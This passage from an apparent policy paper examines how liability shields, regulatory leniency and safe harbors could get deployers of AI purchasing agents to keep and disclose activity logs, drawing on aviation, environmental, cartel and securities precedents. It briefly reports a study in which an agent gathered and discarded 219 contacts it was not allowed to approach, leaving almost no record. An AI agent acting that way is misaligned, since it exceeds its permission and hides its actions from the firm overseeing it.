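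They thought real discounts were often too small, and gave other reasons why violators keep quiet. Some underestimate the risk of getting caught, and others know they are harder to catch than most. Some don't realize they have broken a rule. This is a serious problem with agents, because a deployer without logs may not know of any violation to disclose.

The result also depends on the confession ending the deployer's liability. The supplier can still sue a deployer that has paid a reduced fine, and may use the confession as evidence. Deployers therefore have a reason to report minor violations, which nobody will sue over, and to keep quiet about serious ones.

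### When monitoring creates evidence

Kaplow and Shavell's violators mostly know what they did, but a company has to find out what its employees did. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that liability can discourage a company from looking. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) developed this argument for companies that are strictly liable for their employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring lowers such a company's fines by deterring some wrongdoing, but raises them by helping the authorities prove the wrongdoing that still happens.

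In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities detect one case in five, so the company can expect one fine. If the company does monitor, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half the cases. The company can then expect one and a half fines and has to pay for the monitoring too, so it is worse off even though misconduct falls by 40 percent.

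A larger fine makes this worse. Monitoring adds $500,000 to the company's expected fines when the fine is $1 million, and $5 million when the fine is $10 million. Arlen later told Corporate Crime Reporter that strict liability of this kind "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate" (*NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*).

Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls, which is similar to keeping a log of an agent's activity. The recordings will deter some fraud, but the government can also use them against the brokerage. Arlen and Kraakman note that the government obtained evidence of alleged wrongdoing at the trading firm Princeton Newport from the firm's own documents and taped calls.

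They distinguish such policing measures from preventive measures, which make misconduct harder without making it easier to detect. A spending limit on the purchasing agent is preventive. It stops bad orders and leaves no new evidence, so ordinary liability already gives the pump maker a reason to set one. A log, by contrast, helps the supplier's case even when the company could not prevent the loss. Lawmakers with a limited discount should therefore offer it for logs and incident reports before offering it for spending limits.

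#### Arlen and Kraakman's remedies

One remedy is an evidentiary privilege for the company's own findings. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that prosecutors could ignore what a company had told them. They also objected that a full privilege would protect the employees who had broken the law. If a privilege kept q1 at 0.2, the log would no longer endanger the pump maker, but the company would still have no reason to spend $10,000 on disclosure.

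Another remedy lowers the fine as detection improves. Suppose each violation does $1 million of harm. The fine would be $5 million if the authorities detect one violation in five, and $2 million if they detect half. The company then expects to pay $1 million per violation either way, and it saves that amount whenever monitoring prevents one. The 67 percent shield in the pump maker's case also keeps the expected payment the same, by offsetting the better evidence.

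For most misconduct, Arlen and Kraakman preferred a high penalty for companies that don't monitor, investigate and report, and a lower penalty for companies that do. The lower penalty should still equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that even a cooperative company pays for the harm on average. Full immunity is too generous by this standard.

They also point out that the discount must persuade the company to monitor before anything goes wrong, and then to report what it finds. Suppose the pump maker has accepted the 83 percent shield and discovers a $5 million error that the supplier has not traced to the agent. If reporting the error makes liability certain, the company pays about $833,000. If it keeps quiet and someone finds out, it loses the shield and pays $5 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above one in six.

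#### Does the argument carry over to AI agents?

Arlen and Kraakman were mainly writing about people who break the law on purpose. Monitoring deters employees because they fear dismissal or prosecution, but an AI purchasing agent faces neither. Its log reduces bad orders only if somebody reads it and fixes what caused them. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) studied agents working for small firms and found that the record-keeping component had no effect on any measure of the agents' behavior. If that is typical, a log on its own exposes the company to the full added legal risk without reducing accidents.

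Good evidence from cybersecurity shows that companies avoid creating records. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals. Some lawyers said they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Lawyers put even tighter limits on written reports after a court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs the forensic report on its 2019 data breach (Route Fifty, *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing*, 2022). The interviews don't measure how many reports went unwritten, but they show lawyers giving the advice that Arlen's theory predicts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns of the same problem with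 investigations of agent failures.

### When a duty to disclose discourages learning

Forcing companies to disclose what they know about product risks can backfire, as Polinsky and Shavell (2012) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. When disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good news and hides bad news. Having to publish both makes the information worth less to the company, so fewer companies pay to find out.

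Suppose a company earns $1 million if it never tests its product. A good result would raise its profit to $1.4 million and a bad one would lower it to $800,000, with equal chances. If it must publish the result, a test is worth $100,000 to it on average. If it may hide a bad result, customers become a little suspicious of silence, and a silent company earns perhaps $950,000. A test is then worth $225,000, because the company gains $450,000 half the time and loses nothing otherwise. If the test costs $150,000, the company will buy it only if it is free to hide a bad result. (These numbers are also invented, but they follow the steps of the model.)

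Customers cannot assume the worst about a silent company, because some silent companies never ran a test. Polinsky and Shavell therefore found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes companies share more of what they know, but they may learn less because they may run fewer tests.

The result stays the same under negligence if courts set the standard correctly. Companies take due care to avoid liability, so customers bear the remaining losses and still want to know about the risks. The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability. Customers get full compensation for any harm, so they do not care how risky the product is, and the company loses no sales by revealing bad news. The company still has a reason to learn about the risk because it must know its costs to set its price.

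Polinsky and Shavell's result differs from Arlen's, where strict liability causes the problem, because they assume that a strictly liable company pays for every harm. In Arlen's model, it pays only when somebody detects the wrongdoing. Strict liability therefore removes a company's fear of records only if victims can recover damages without them. If the pump maker paid for every bad order, with or without a log, q0 and q1 would both be 1. The log would then cost it only the $10,000 for disclosure, and a shield of just over 10 percent would be enough.

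Polinsky and Shavell add that a strictly liable company may even want to reveal bad news when its customers can protect themselves. The same reasoning applies to agent identifiers. If the pump maker had to pay for every bad order, it would want suppliers to know when an agent had placed an order, so that they would question anything odd. Suppliers would need a reason to check, such as a rule that reduces their damages if they ignore an obvious error.

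#### Logs that nobody creates

For a deployer, "learning about risks" can mean just switching on a log and keeping it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a company has the information. Because a subpoena may turn up a hidden log but not one that never existed, a rule that makes companies hand over whatever logs they have could lead some of them to keep fewer.

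*Intent Drift at SME Scale* gives an example of how little record an agent's actions may leave. In the runs without added controls, the agent collected and then discarded 219 contacts that the firm was not allowed to approach. Its queries were not recorded, and the only trace was a transcript that nobody kept. If a regulator had asked what the agent did last quarter, the firm could have shown only the sent emails.

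Companies also have legitimate reasons to delete logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording every component's inputs and outputs, with timestamps and identifiers, but warns that the logs can contain personal information. Some developers and deployers already keep such data only for limited periods. A court would struggle to tell a company that is protecting its customers' privacy from one that wants to destroy evidence. Technology is a smaller obstacle, since *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that the core tools for reconstructing what an agent did are feasible to build.

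The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to keep logs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that systems the act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically, and that their deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agent that buys brass fittings probably isn't high-risk, so these rules wouldn't apply to it.

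### Who joins?

Companies differ in their records, accident rates and wealth. The table changes one feature of the pump maker at a time. Disclosure costs $10,000 unless otherwise noted.

| Deployer | What is different | Baseline liability a year | How much liability the shield must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | Nothing | $20,000 | More than 83% |
| Firm with clean records | A log lowers its chance of liability to 0.05 | $20,000 | None; it gains from keeping a log anyway |
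| Firm that already keeps logs | Its chance of liability is 0.6 either way, and sharing the logs costs $2,000 | $60,000 | More than 3% |
| Firm with a riskier agent | 4% yearly chance of a loss | $40,000 | More than 75% |
| Firm with a safer agent | 1% yearly chance of a loss | $10,000 | No shield is enough |
| Firm with $3 million in assets | It cannot pay a full award | $12,000 | More than 97% |
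| Firm with $2 million in assets | It cannot pay a full award | $8,000 | No shield is enough |

Lawmakers learn the least from the firms that are easiest to attract. A 50 percent shield would bring in only the firm with clean records and the firm that already keeps logs. At the firm that already keeps logs, the shield would cut the average compensation for suppliers from $60,000 to $30,000 a year without producing any new logs. The firm would share its existing logs, which may have some value, but it would have done so for a much smaller shield.

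The value of the trade depends on both how many accidents a deployer has and how damaging its records are. The firm with the safer agent stays out because its liability is too small to justify the paperwork. The firm with the riskier agent has more to gain, and an 80 percent shield would attract it but not the pump maker. Firms with more accidents probably also have worse records, which makes disclosure more dangerous for them. Without data on both accidents and records, we can't say whether a large shield would mostly attract careful or careless deployers.

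Suppliers would not learn much from a firm's absence from the shield either because, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, silence has several explanations. The firm may have damaging logs, no logs at all, or so few accidents that it didn't bother to apply.

#### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat liability of $100,000 just like liability of $30,000. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives such a firm too little reason to be careful, and protection from lawsuits is worth little to it.

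A shield that cuts liability by 40 percent or less is worth nothing to the firm with $3 million in assets. Even a 40 percent cut only reduces a $5 million award to $3 million, which would still take everything the firm has. If a firm has less than $2.5 million in assets, even full immunity is worth less to it than the $10,000 it would spend on disclosure. A shield is therefore a poor way to get information from a small start-up whose agent handles other people's money, even though the start-up's victims are among those most likely to go unpaid.

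Insurance alone does not solve this. Shavell noted that if the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the person would never have borne. Firms in this position may sensibly buy less cover or none. The law could require them to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance, but Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can shut out firms that have few assets but whose activities would be worthwhile.

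### What would change the answer

The 83 percent figure applies only if the log prevents no accidents. If the pump maker used the log to find the causes of bad orders and halved their number, a 67 percent shield would be enough. The shield could also make the company less careful, which would raise h and leave suppliers worse off than calculated here.

The shield a company needs also depends on who sees the log. Suppose the pump maker could show it to an auditor bound by confidentiality, reducing the cost of disclosure to $2,000. If suppliers could still obtain the log in a lawsuit, the company would need a 70 percent shield. Even free disclosure would lower that figure only to 67 percent, because the company's main worry is that the log could be used as evidence against it.

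The calculation also treats the company as indifferent to risk. Without the shield, it has a 0.4 percent chance each year of paying $5 million. With a cap of $833,000, it has a 1.2 percent chance of paying that amount. A company that would be ruined by a $5 million judgment has more to fear from the first risk, so it might accept a smaller shield than the formula implies.

The hardest number to estimate is q0. Courts have decided few cases about agents, so a company's lawyers can only guess how often a supplier would win without a log. Each company will act on its own guess, but the legislature has to set one shield for all of them. With a shield of 50 percent, the pump maker would join only if it believed q0 was above 0.4.

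## Does leniency from regulators get problems reported?

Aviation, environmental and antitrust regulators have promised lighter penalties to those who report their own violations. Their records give some idea of how the pump maker might respond to a similar offer.

### Aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Similarly, a deployer that quietly fixes its own agent leaves other firms that use the agent without a warning about the problem.

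The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can report a safety problem to it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces aviation rules, sets out the current terms in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Someone who breaks a rule by mistake will not be fined or have their license suspended if they report it to NASA within ten days of when they learned of the violation, or should have. Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence don't qualify, and neither does anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

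Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high. A controller notices and tells the FAA, which can investigate and record a violation. If the pilot reported the mistake to NASA in time, the FAA can't suspend the pilot's license. If the pilot makes a similar mistake two years later, the recorded violation rules out the same protection.

The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement. NASA removes the names and returns the identifying strip to the reporter as a dated receipt. However, it passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

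The pilot therefore has two protections. The FAA can't use the pilot's own report, and it won't impose a penalty even if it learns of the mistake from someone else. Reynard, who directed ASRS, called the first protection essential in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* but thought a reporting system might succeed without the second. Linda Connell, also of NASA, told General Aviation News (2012) that immunity from prosecution had been "the big incentive".

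#### The near-collision program

The FAA had tried immunity before NASA was involved. It believed that pilots were hiding near-collisions for fear of punishment, so from January 1968 it promised not to act against anyone involved in a near-collision that somebody reported. The reports went to the FAA itself, which would withhold names from the public on request. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called reporting under the policy "successful" but gave no figures. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the promise to the end of 1971, and the agency then let it lapse. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still invited reports and said that the agency would respond with corrections, not discipline.

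Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the number of reports fell dramatically and the program collapsed after the immunity ended. This is weak evidence that immunity works. Eisenbraun gives no counts, and the claim comes from testimony at a 1979 congressional hearing by aviation groups that were defending a different immunity. Eisenbraun also dates the end of the immunity to about a year after the program began, but the FAA's own documents show that the immunity lasted four years. A fall in reports is plausible, but its size is unknown.

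Official statistics from the period might not have settled whether leniency gets problems reported, because the counts depended on the FAA's filing as well as on what pilots reported. In the 1980s, a consumer group discovered that many near-collision reports had never reached the FAA's database. The agency then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589, according to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*.

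In May 1971, British politicians disagreed about whether the threat of discipline deterred people from reporting near-collisions between aircraft. Norman Tebbit asked the government for a trial period without disciplinary action over such incidents. The minister, Anthony Grant, refused, saying there was "no evidence" that the prospect of discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit replied that air traffic controllers had told him it deterred them (Hansard (1971)).

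#### Immunity, confidentiality and feedback

The launch of ASRS is better evidence about who should receive reports than about leniency. The FAA started a similar program in 1975, with a limited waiver of penalties, but many pilots and controllers distrusted it. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year, and the waiver stayed in place. The number of reports then rose about tenfold, according to the testimony that Eisenbraun cites, and NASA received 1,464 in the first quarter. The waiver alone can't explain the increase, because it applied before and after the change. NASA's independence probably explains some of it, but the main aviation associations had also dropped their opposition and begun urging members to take part.

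In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. Bond said the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. He also complained that one airline was handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond's critics replied that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within 45 days. They also cited a study that found only about 3 percent of reports involved enforcement matters. Most reporters therefore had no penalty to escape, although some may have filed because they weren't sure whether they faced one.

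The two sides compromised. The original waiver had protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it. From July 1979 it protected only the person who filed, and only if that person had no earlier violation. Reports still kept growing, from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The narrower waiver may even have inflated the count, as Eisenbraun foresaw, because two pilots in the same cockpit now each had to file a report to be protected.

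People also report because they can see that it makes a difference. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if nothing came of it. NASA sends each reporter a receipt and a copy of its safety newsletter within days. One pilot reported that a controller near Las Vegas had let him descend to 3,500 feet at night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

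The US rail industry copied the system with much less success. NASA collects the reports there too, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but in rail the company decides whether to take part, as a deployer would.

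#### Denmark

The largest reported increase comes from Denmark. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes. A law passed that year protected them from penalties for what they reported, except in cases such as gross negligence, and made the reports confidential. Reports at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system.

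We can't credit the whole increase in Danish reports to immunity either. The same law made reporting compulsory and allowed penalties for controllers who didn't report. Naviair also encouraged its staff to report, and they may have begun to report smaller events than before. Because all these changes came together, the Danish figures show that the package worked, but not how much of the increase immunity alone would have produced.

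#### What stays hidden

Even successful voluntary systems miss many incidents. The FAA used to rely on controllers and pilots to report when aircraft flew too close together. Bellamy (2013) reported that after the FAA introduced software to detect these cases automatically, the recorded number doubled to 4,394 in 2012. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting rather than more incidents. An anonymous NASA survey of pilots also found at least twice as many near-collisions as official monitoring, according to an unnamed source in AviationPros' *Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety*.

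NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens. ASRS can reveal that controllers near Las Vegas are sending pilots toward high ground, but it can't measure how often pilots make mistakes or whether they make fewer than last year. A count of incidents reported by AI deployers would have the same limits.

### Environmental audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers leniency to companies, so its program more closely matches the AI proposals. Its Audit Policy dates from 1995 and took its current form in 2000. To qualify, a company must tell the EPA about a violation within 21 days of finding it, normally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent it from happening again. The company must have found the violation voluntarily, so a leak detected by legally required monitoring doesn't count. It must also report the violation before the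 agency or a private plaintiff would have found it. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and most repeat violations.

In return, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine, but it may still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. Suppose a company faces a fine of $120,000, of which $20,000 is what it saved by delaying repairs. If it found the violation through a systematic audit, it pays only the $20,000. If it found the violation by chance but met the other conditions, the EPA waives 75 percent of the punitive part, and the company pays $45,000.

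In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that recent inspections and other enforcement measures made facilities more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy. State laws that gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed themselves also made disclosure more likely. More than 20 states had passed audit laws, mostly in the 1990s. Some granted immunity, some kept audit reports out of court, and some did both.

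This is the best evidence that leniency and the threat of detection both matter for firms, but regulators don't choose which plants to inspect at random. If they target plants they suspect, those plants may disclose more simply because they have more violations. States that passed immunity laws may also have differed from other states in ways that affected disclosure.

The violations that companies disclosed were mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared them with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed ones were more likely to concern reporting and record-keeping than pollution itself. The theory of self-reporting predicts this when disclosure doesn't end a company's liability, since few people sue over a missing form. Another possible explanation is that audits are better at finding missing forms than leaks. A regulator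 of AI agents might likewise receive many reports about late log reviews and few about wrong orders that cost suppliers money.

#### Do the companies that disclose improve?

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later, a further benefit that the Audit Policy doesn't promise. Facilities with poor records gained more than those with good records. A company could therefore report a trivial violation to keep inspectors from finding a serious one.

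*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that disclosed violations. This lighter oversight appeared to be justified, because on average those companies went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance.

However, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that among plants covered by the Clean Air Act, those with poor compliance histories were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, while those under heavy surveillance were more likely to. If Stafford's result also holds for these plants, regulators were reducing scrutiny most for the companies that most needed it. An agency that offers leniency to AI deployers should keep inspecting those that accept it, at least until they have a good record.

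### Cartels

In August 1993, the US Justice Department changed its leniency program for members of cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. A firm that confessed before any investigation began, along with its cooperating employees, would now automatically escape criminal prosecution if the firm met the conditions. A firm could also qualify after an investigation had started. Only the first firm to come forward could get leniency. According to the department, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

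Nobody can count the cartels that stay secret, so a rise in confessions doesn't prove that there are fewer cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller instead studied the pattern of discoveries over 20 years. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the leniency reform. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both. Using a model, he estimated that the reform raised the rate of detection by 62 percent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent.

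These estimates depend on the model, and there was no comparison group of cartels unaffected by the reform. Other changes in enforcement during the 1990s may also have contributed. Still, a rise followed by a fall is hard to explain by an increase in the department's paperwork alone.

Leniency works well against price-fixing because several firms know the secret. Suppose two firms fix prices, each faces a $100 million fine, and the government has a 10 percent chance of catching them without a confession. If both are sure to stay quiet, each expects to pay $10 million. But suppose one of them thinks there is a 30 percent chance the other will confess. Silence then costs it $37 million on average, while if it confesses first, it pays no fine. Each firm also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes silence riskier still.

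Leniency has to go only to the first firm that confesses. If every firm that confessed received it, each would have less reason to confess early, because it could wait to see what the others did.

### Would leniency work on a deployer?

A regulator can waive only the penalties it could impose. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license and the EPA can fine a factory, but in most of the US no agency would punish the pump maker for ordering too many brass fittings. The pump maker has to worry about the machine shop's lawsuit, which a regulator can't waive. Regulators can offer more leniency where agents do regulated work, such as lending or giving medical advice, or where they mislead consumers.

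#### The chance of getting caught

Pilots know that a controller or another crew may have seen their mistake, and factory operators know that inspectors may arrive, but the pump maker may hold the only evidence of what its agent did. Automatic detection worked for the FAA because the agency controlled the detection system. An activity log could do the same for agents, but the deployer decides whether to keep it and who sees it.

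Random inspections of logs would make it riskier for deployers to stay silent. Agent identifiers would too, since a supplier that knows an agent placed a strange order can complain to the regulator. Without measures like these, a promise of leniency would mostly attract deployers that expected to be caught anyway.

The race to confess doesn't arise when one firm holds all the evidence. But the agent's developer, or the platform it runs on, will often have its own records. If a regulator offered leniency to whichever firm reported first, the pump maker would have to consider whether the developer might report before it did. This would work only if the developer could also be penalized and the contract between the two firms didn't stop either from reporting. It wouldn't affect a deployer that runs the whole system itself.

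#### What the promise should cover

ASRS excludes accidents, and the Audit Policy excludes violations that do serious harm. A similar program for agents might exclude the fittings order but accept a report from a factory where a clerk spotted the extra zero before the order went out. Nobody lost anything in the second case, so no victim would feel cheated by leniency, and other manufacturers could learn as much from it as from the first.

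Such cases would probably be common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. They note that researchers agree people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. A narrow promise could therefore still bring in most of the useful information, provided deployers notice their near misses and have a reason to report them.

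#### Who should receive the reports

The FAA's experience in 1975 and 1976 is a good argument for sending reports to a body that can't punish anyone. But confidentiality would be harder to guarantee for a deployer than for a pilot. Once NASA removes the names of the pilot and the airline, the incident could have happened to any of thousands of crews. If only one pump maker uses a certain AI purchasing agent, competitors could identify the company from the details that make the report useful. Wei and Heim have other reasons for doubting that the aviation model suits AI. AI firms compete in ways that discourage sharing, and their products cause harm in many industries instead of one. The FAA also runs some of its programs with labor unions, which hardly exist in AI.

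#### Fixing the problem

The Audit Policy requires the company itself to correct the violation, while ASRS leaves corrections to whoever controls the cause, such as the FAA when its own procedures are at fault. An agent program would need both arrangements. The pump maker could add a spending limit within a day, but it couldn't correct a model that misreads quantities. If the report never reached the developer, all of the developer's other customers would still be at risk.

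#### Individuals and firms

Aviation's promises mostly protect individuals, while the AI proposals protect firms. A pilot who faces suspension could lose their livelihood, and filing a report is quick and free. A firm weighs a possible fine against legal fees, lost customers and the risk that the report will help someone sue. The rise in Danish reports is therefore weak evidence of how many deployers would come forward. The EPA's record is a better guide, and it suggests that some would, mainly to report minor matters and mainly when they expected an inspection.

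The nearest equivalent of the pilot is the purchasing clerk who clicked "approve" without reading the order. The clerk has little to fear from a regulator but could be fired, so a government waiver wouldn't help unless the employer also agreed not to punish mistakes. Many airlines have made such agreements with their pilots' unions and the FAA, under which pilots report to the company. NASA warns that a company running its own system may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad, so the clerk would also need a way to report to an outside body without the pump maker's permission.

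## Does protection from private lawsuits produce more disclosure?

The pump maker worries most about the machine shop's lawsuit, which no regulator can waive. Lawmakers have tried to ease similar worries in securities and medicine. Companies that make forecasts for investors get some protection from shareholders' lawsuits, and hospitals and doctors can keep some of what they say about their mistakes out of court.

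### The safe harbor for forecasts

Suppose a listed company predicts that it will earn $2 a share but earns only $1.20. The share price falls, and people who bought shares after the forecast sue. Congress worried that lawsuits like this discouraged managers from talking about the future, so it created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as earnings forecasts and business plans, in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995.

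Under the U.S. Code, the company can qualify for the safe harbor by labeling the forecast as forward-looking and attaching "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. The safe harbor also applies if the shareholders can't prove that the executive who approved the forecast actually knew it was false. Since either condition is enough, the wording seems to protect even a forecast that the executive knew was false, if the warnings were good enough.

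The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, can still act. It doesn't cover forecasts made in a company's first sale of shares to the public, or most forecasts by a company that broke the antifraud rules in the previous three years.

It also doesn't cover statements about the past. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a warning of a "possible risk" isn't meaningful if the company knows the risk is already happening. A similar safe harbor for AI agents might protect the pump maker's prediction that its agent will make few mistakes, but it wouldn't protect an incident report about the brass fittings, which would be far more useful to other manufacturers.

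The act doesn't define "meaningful". *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014 working paper; journal article 2016) collects the tests that Congress and the courts have suggested. A congressional report said that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". Courts have refused protection when warnings were cursory, stayed the same while the risks changed, or were too cryptic for an average investor. But a company doesn't have to mention every risk, or even the one that eventually makes its forecast wrong.

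### Did companies forecast more?

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, more of them issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if the act caused it. The forecasts were no less accurate than before.

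An earlier version of the study compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Stanford Business School (1998) reported that most of the increase came from good news about the distant future and bad news about the near future. It also noted that the SEC had found little effect on disclosure. Rosen argued in a law review article, about two and a half years after the act, that the safe harbor had "wholly failed" to bring out more forward-looking information.

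Johnson and colleagues have the better evidence on the industries they studied, but the act applied nationwide, so they had no comparison group of similar US companies that it didn't affect. The act also made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring in general. The safe harbor may therefore explain only part of the increase.

Critics feared the act would give companies a "license to lie". The accuracy results suggest it didn't, but market pressure alone doesn't keep forecasts honest. Phillip Stocken, whose research Knowledge at Wharton describes, found that managers bias their forecasts, but less so when they are more likely to be caught.

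### Two studies that disagree

Later researchers looked for legal changes that affected some companies and not others. In *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) used the "universal demand" laws that 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005. These laws apply to derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf, and make shareholders ask the board to sue before they do so themselves. The board usually refuses, since most of its members are often among the accused, and judges typically accept the refusal.

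After these laws, companies disclosed more than similar companies in other states. By the researchers' measures, the number of earnings forecasts rose by about 12 percent, the number of voluntary filings about company events by 8 percent, and the length of management's discussion of results by 7 percent. Companies issued more forecasts of both good and bad news, and their forecasts became more precise.

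In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), Houston, Lin and colleagues found the opposite. They studied the effect of a 1999 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, that made securities class actions harder to bring there. Shareholders now had to give facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere.

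*Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (American Accounting Association, 2019) compares 467 companies in the western states with 467 similar ones elsewhere. Before the ruling, the two groups made forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. When the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007 and lawsuits became easier again in the West, companies there became more likely to make forecasts.

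Houston and colleagues also found fewer forecasts in Nevada after a 2001 law reduced the risk of lawsuits. A separate study found that companies with more of their trading abroad cut their forecasts more after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling stopped people who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in US courts.

#### Why the results differ

Investors may sue a company over a forecast that turns out wrong or for failing to warn them about bad news. Protection from lawsuits therefore removes one reason to stay silent but also one reason to disclose.

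Suppose a company knows in February that its earnings will be far below what investors expect. If it says nothing, it expects to lose $10 million in lawsuits. If it warns investors, fewer of them will buy at too high a price, and the expected loss falls to $4 million. The warning saves $6 million, so the company issues it even though the bad publicity costs $4 million. The same company would gain $1.5 million from publishing a forecast for next year, but it doesn't publish one because that would add $2 million in expected lawsuit losses.

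Now suppose a court ruling halves all these lawsuit costs. The warning saves only $3 million, which is less than the bad publicity costs, so the company keeps quiet. The long-range forecast adds only $1 million in risk, so the company publishes it. The number of disclosures hasn't changed, but investors have lost the one they needed most. (The figures are invented.)

*The Effect of Managerial Litigation Risk on Earnings Warnings* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that after the universal demand laws, companies issued more long-range forecasts and fewer short-range ones. Companies facing large earnings shortfalls issued fewer warnings, but companies were as likely as before to tell investors about large positive surprises. The overall increase in disclosure that Bourveau and colleagues found could therefore hide a decline in disclosure of urgent bad news.

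The universal demand studies also have a more basic problem. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, a summary by Toynbee (2021) of research with three colleagues, reported that the laws had no significant effect on the number of derivative lawsuits between 1996 and 2015. Such lawsuits were rare in these states anyway. The apparent effects on disclosure disappeared after small changes to the statistical model, and some changes in company behavior had begun before the laws. Bourveau and colleagues tested for earlier changes and found none, but their result on forecasts depends on only the last five states to adopt the laws.

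Researchers still use these laws to study litigation risk. *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* (Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma, 2025) found that executives' trades in their own companies' shares became more profitable once the laws were in place. If Toynbee and colleagues are right, this result is in doubt too.

The Ninth Circuit study is more convincing because the ruling clearly affected lawsuits. Class actions fell by 50 percent more there than in other circuits, and the effect on forecasts reversed when the law changed back. However, the technology bust of the early 2000s may have hit California especially hard, and the study's matching of companies may not fully correct for that.

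#### Protection only for those who disclose

The 1995 safe harbor also differs from the later changes in that it protects only companies that make forecasts. The Ninth Circuit's ruling interpreting the act made it harder to sue silent companies too, which weakened their reason to warn investors. This difference could explain why forecasts rose after the act but fell after the ruling.

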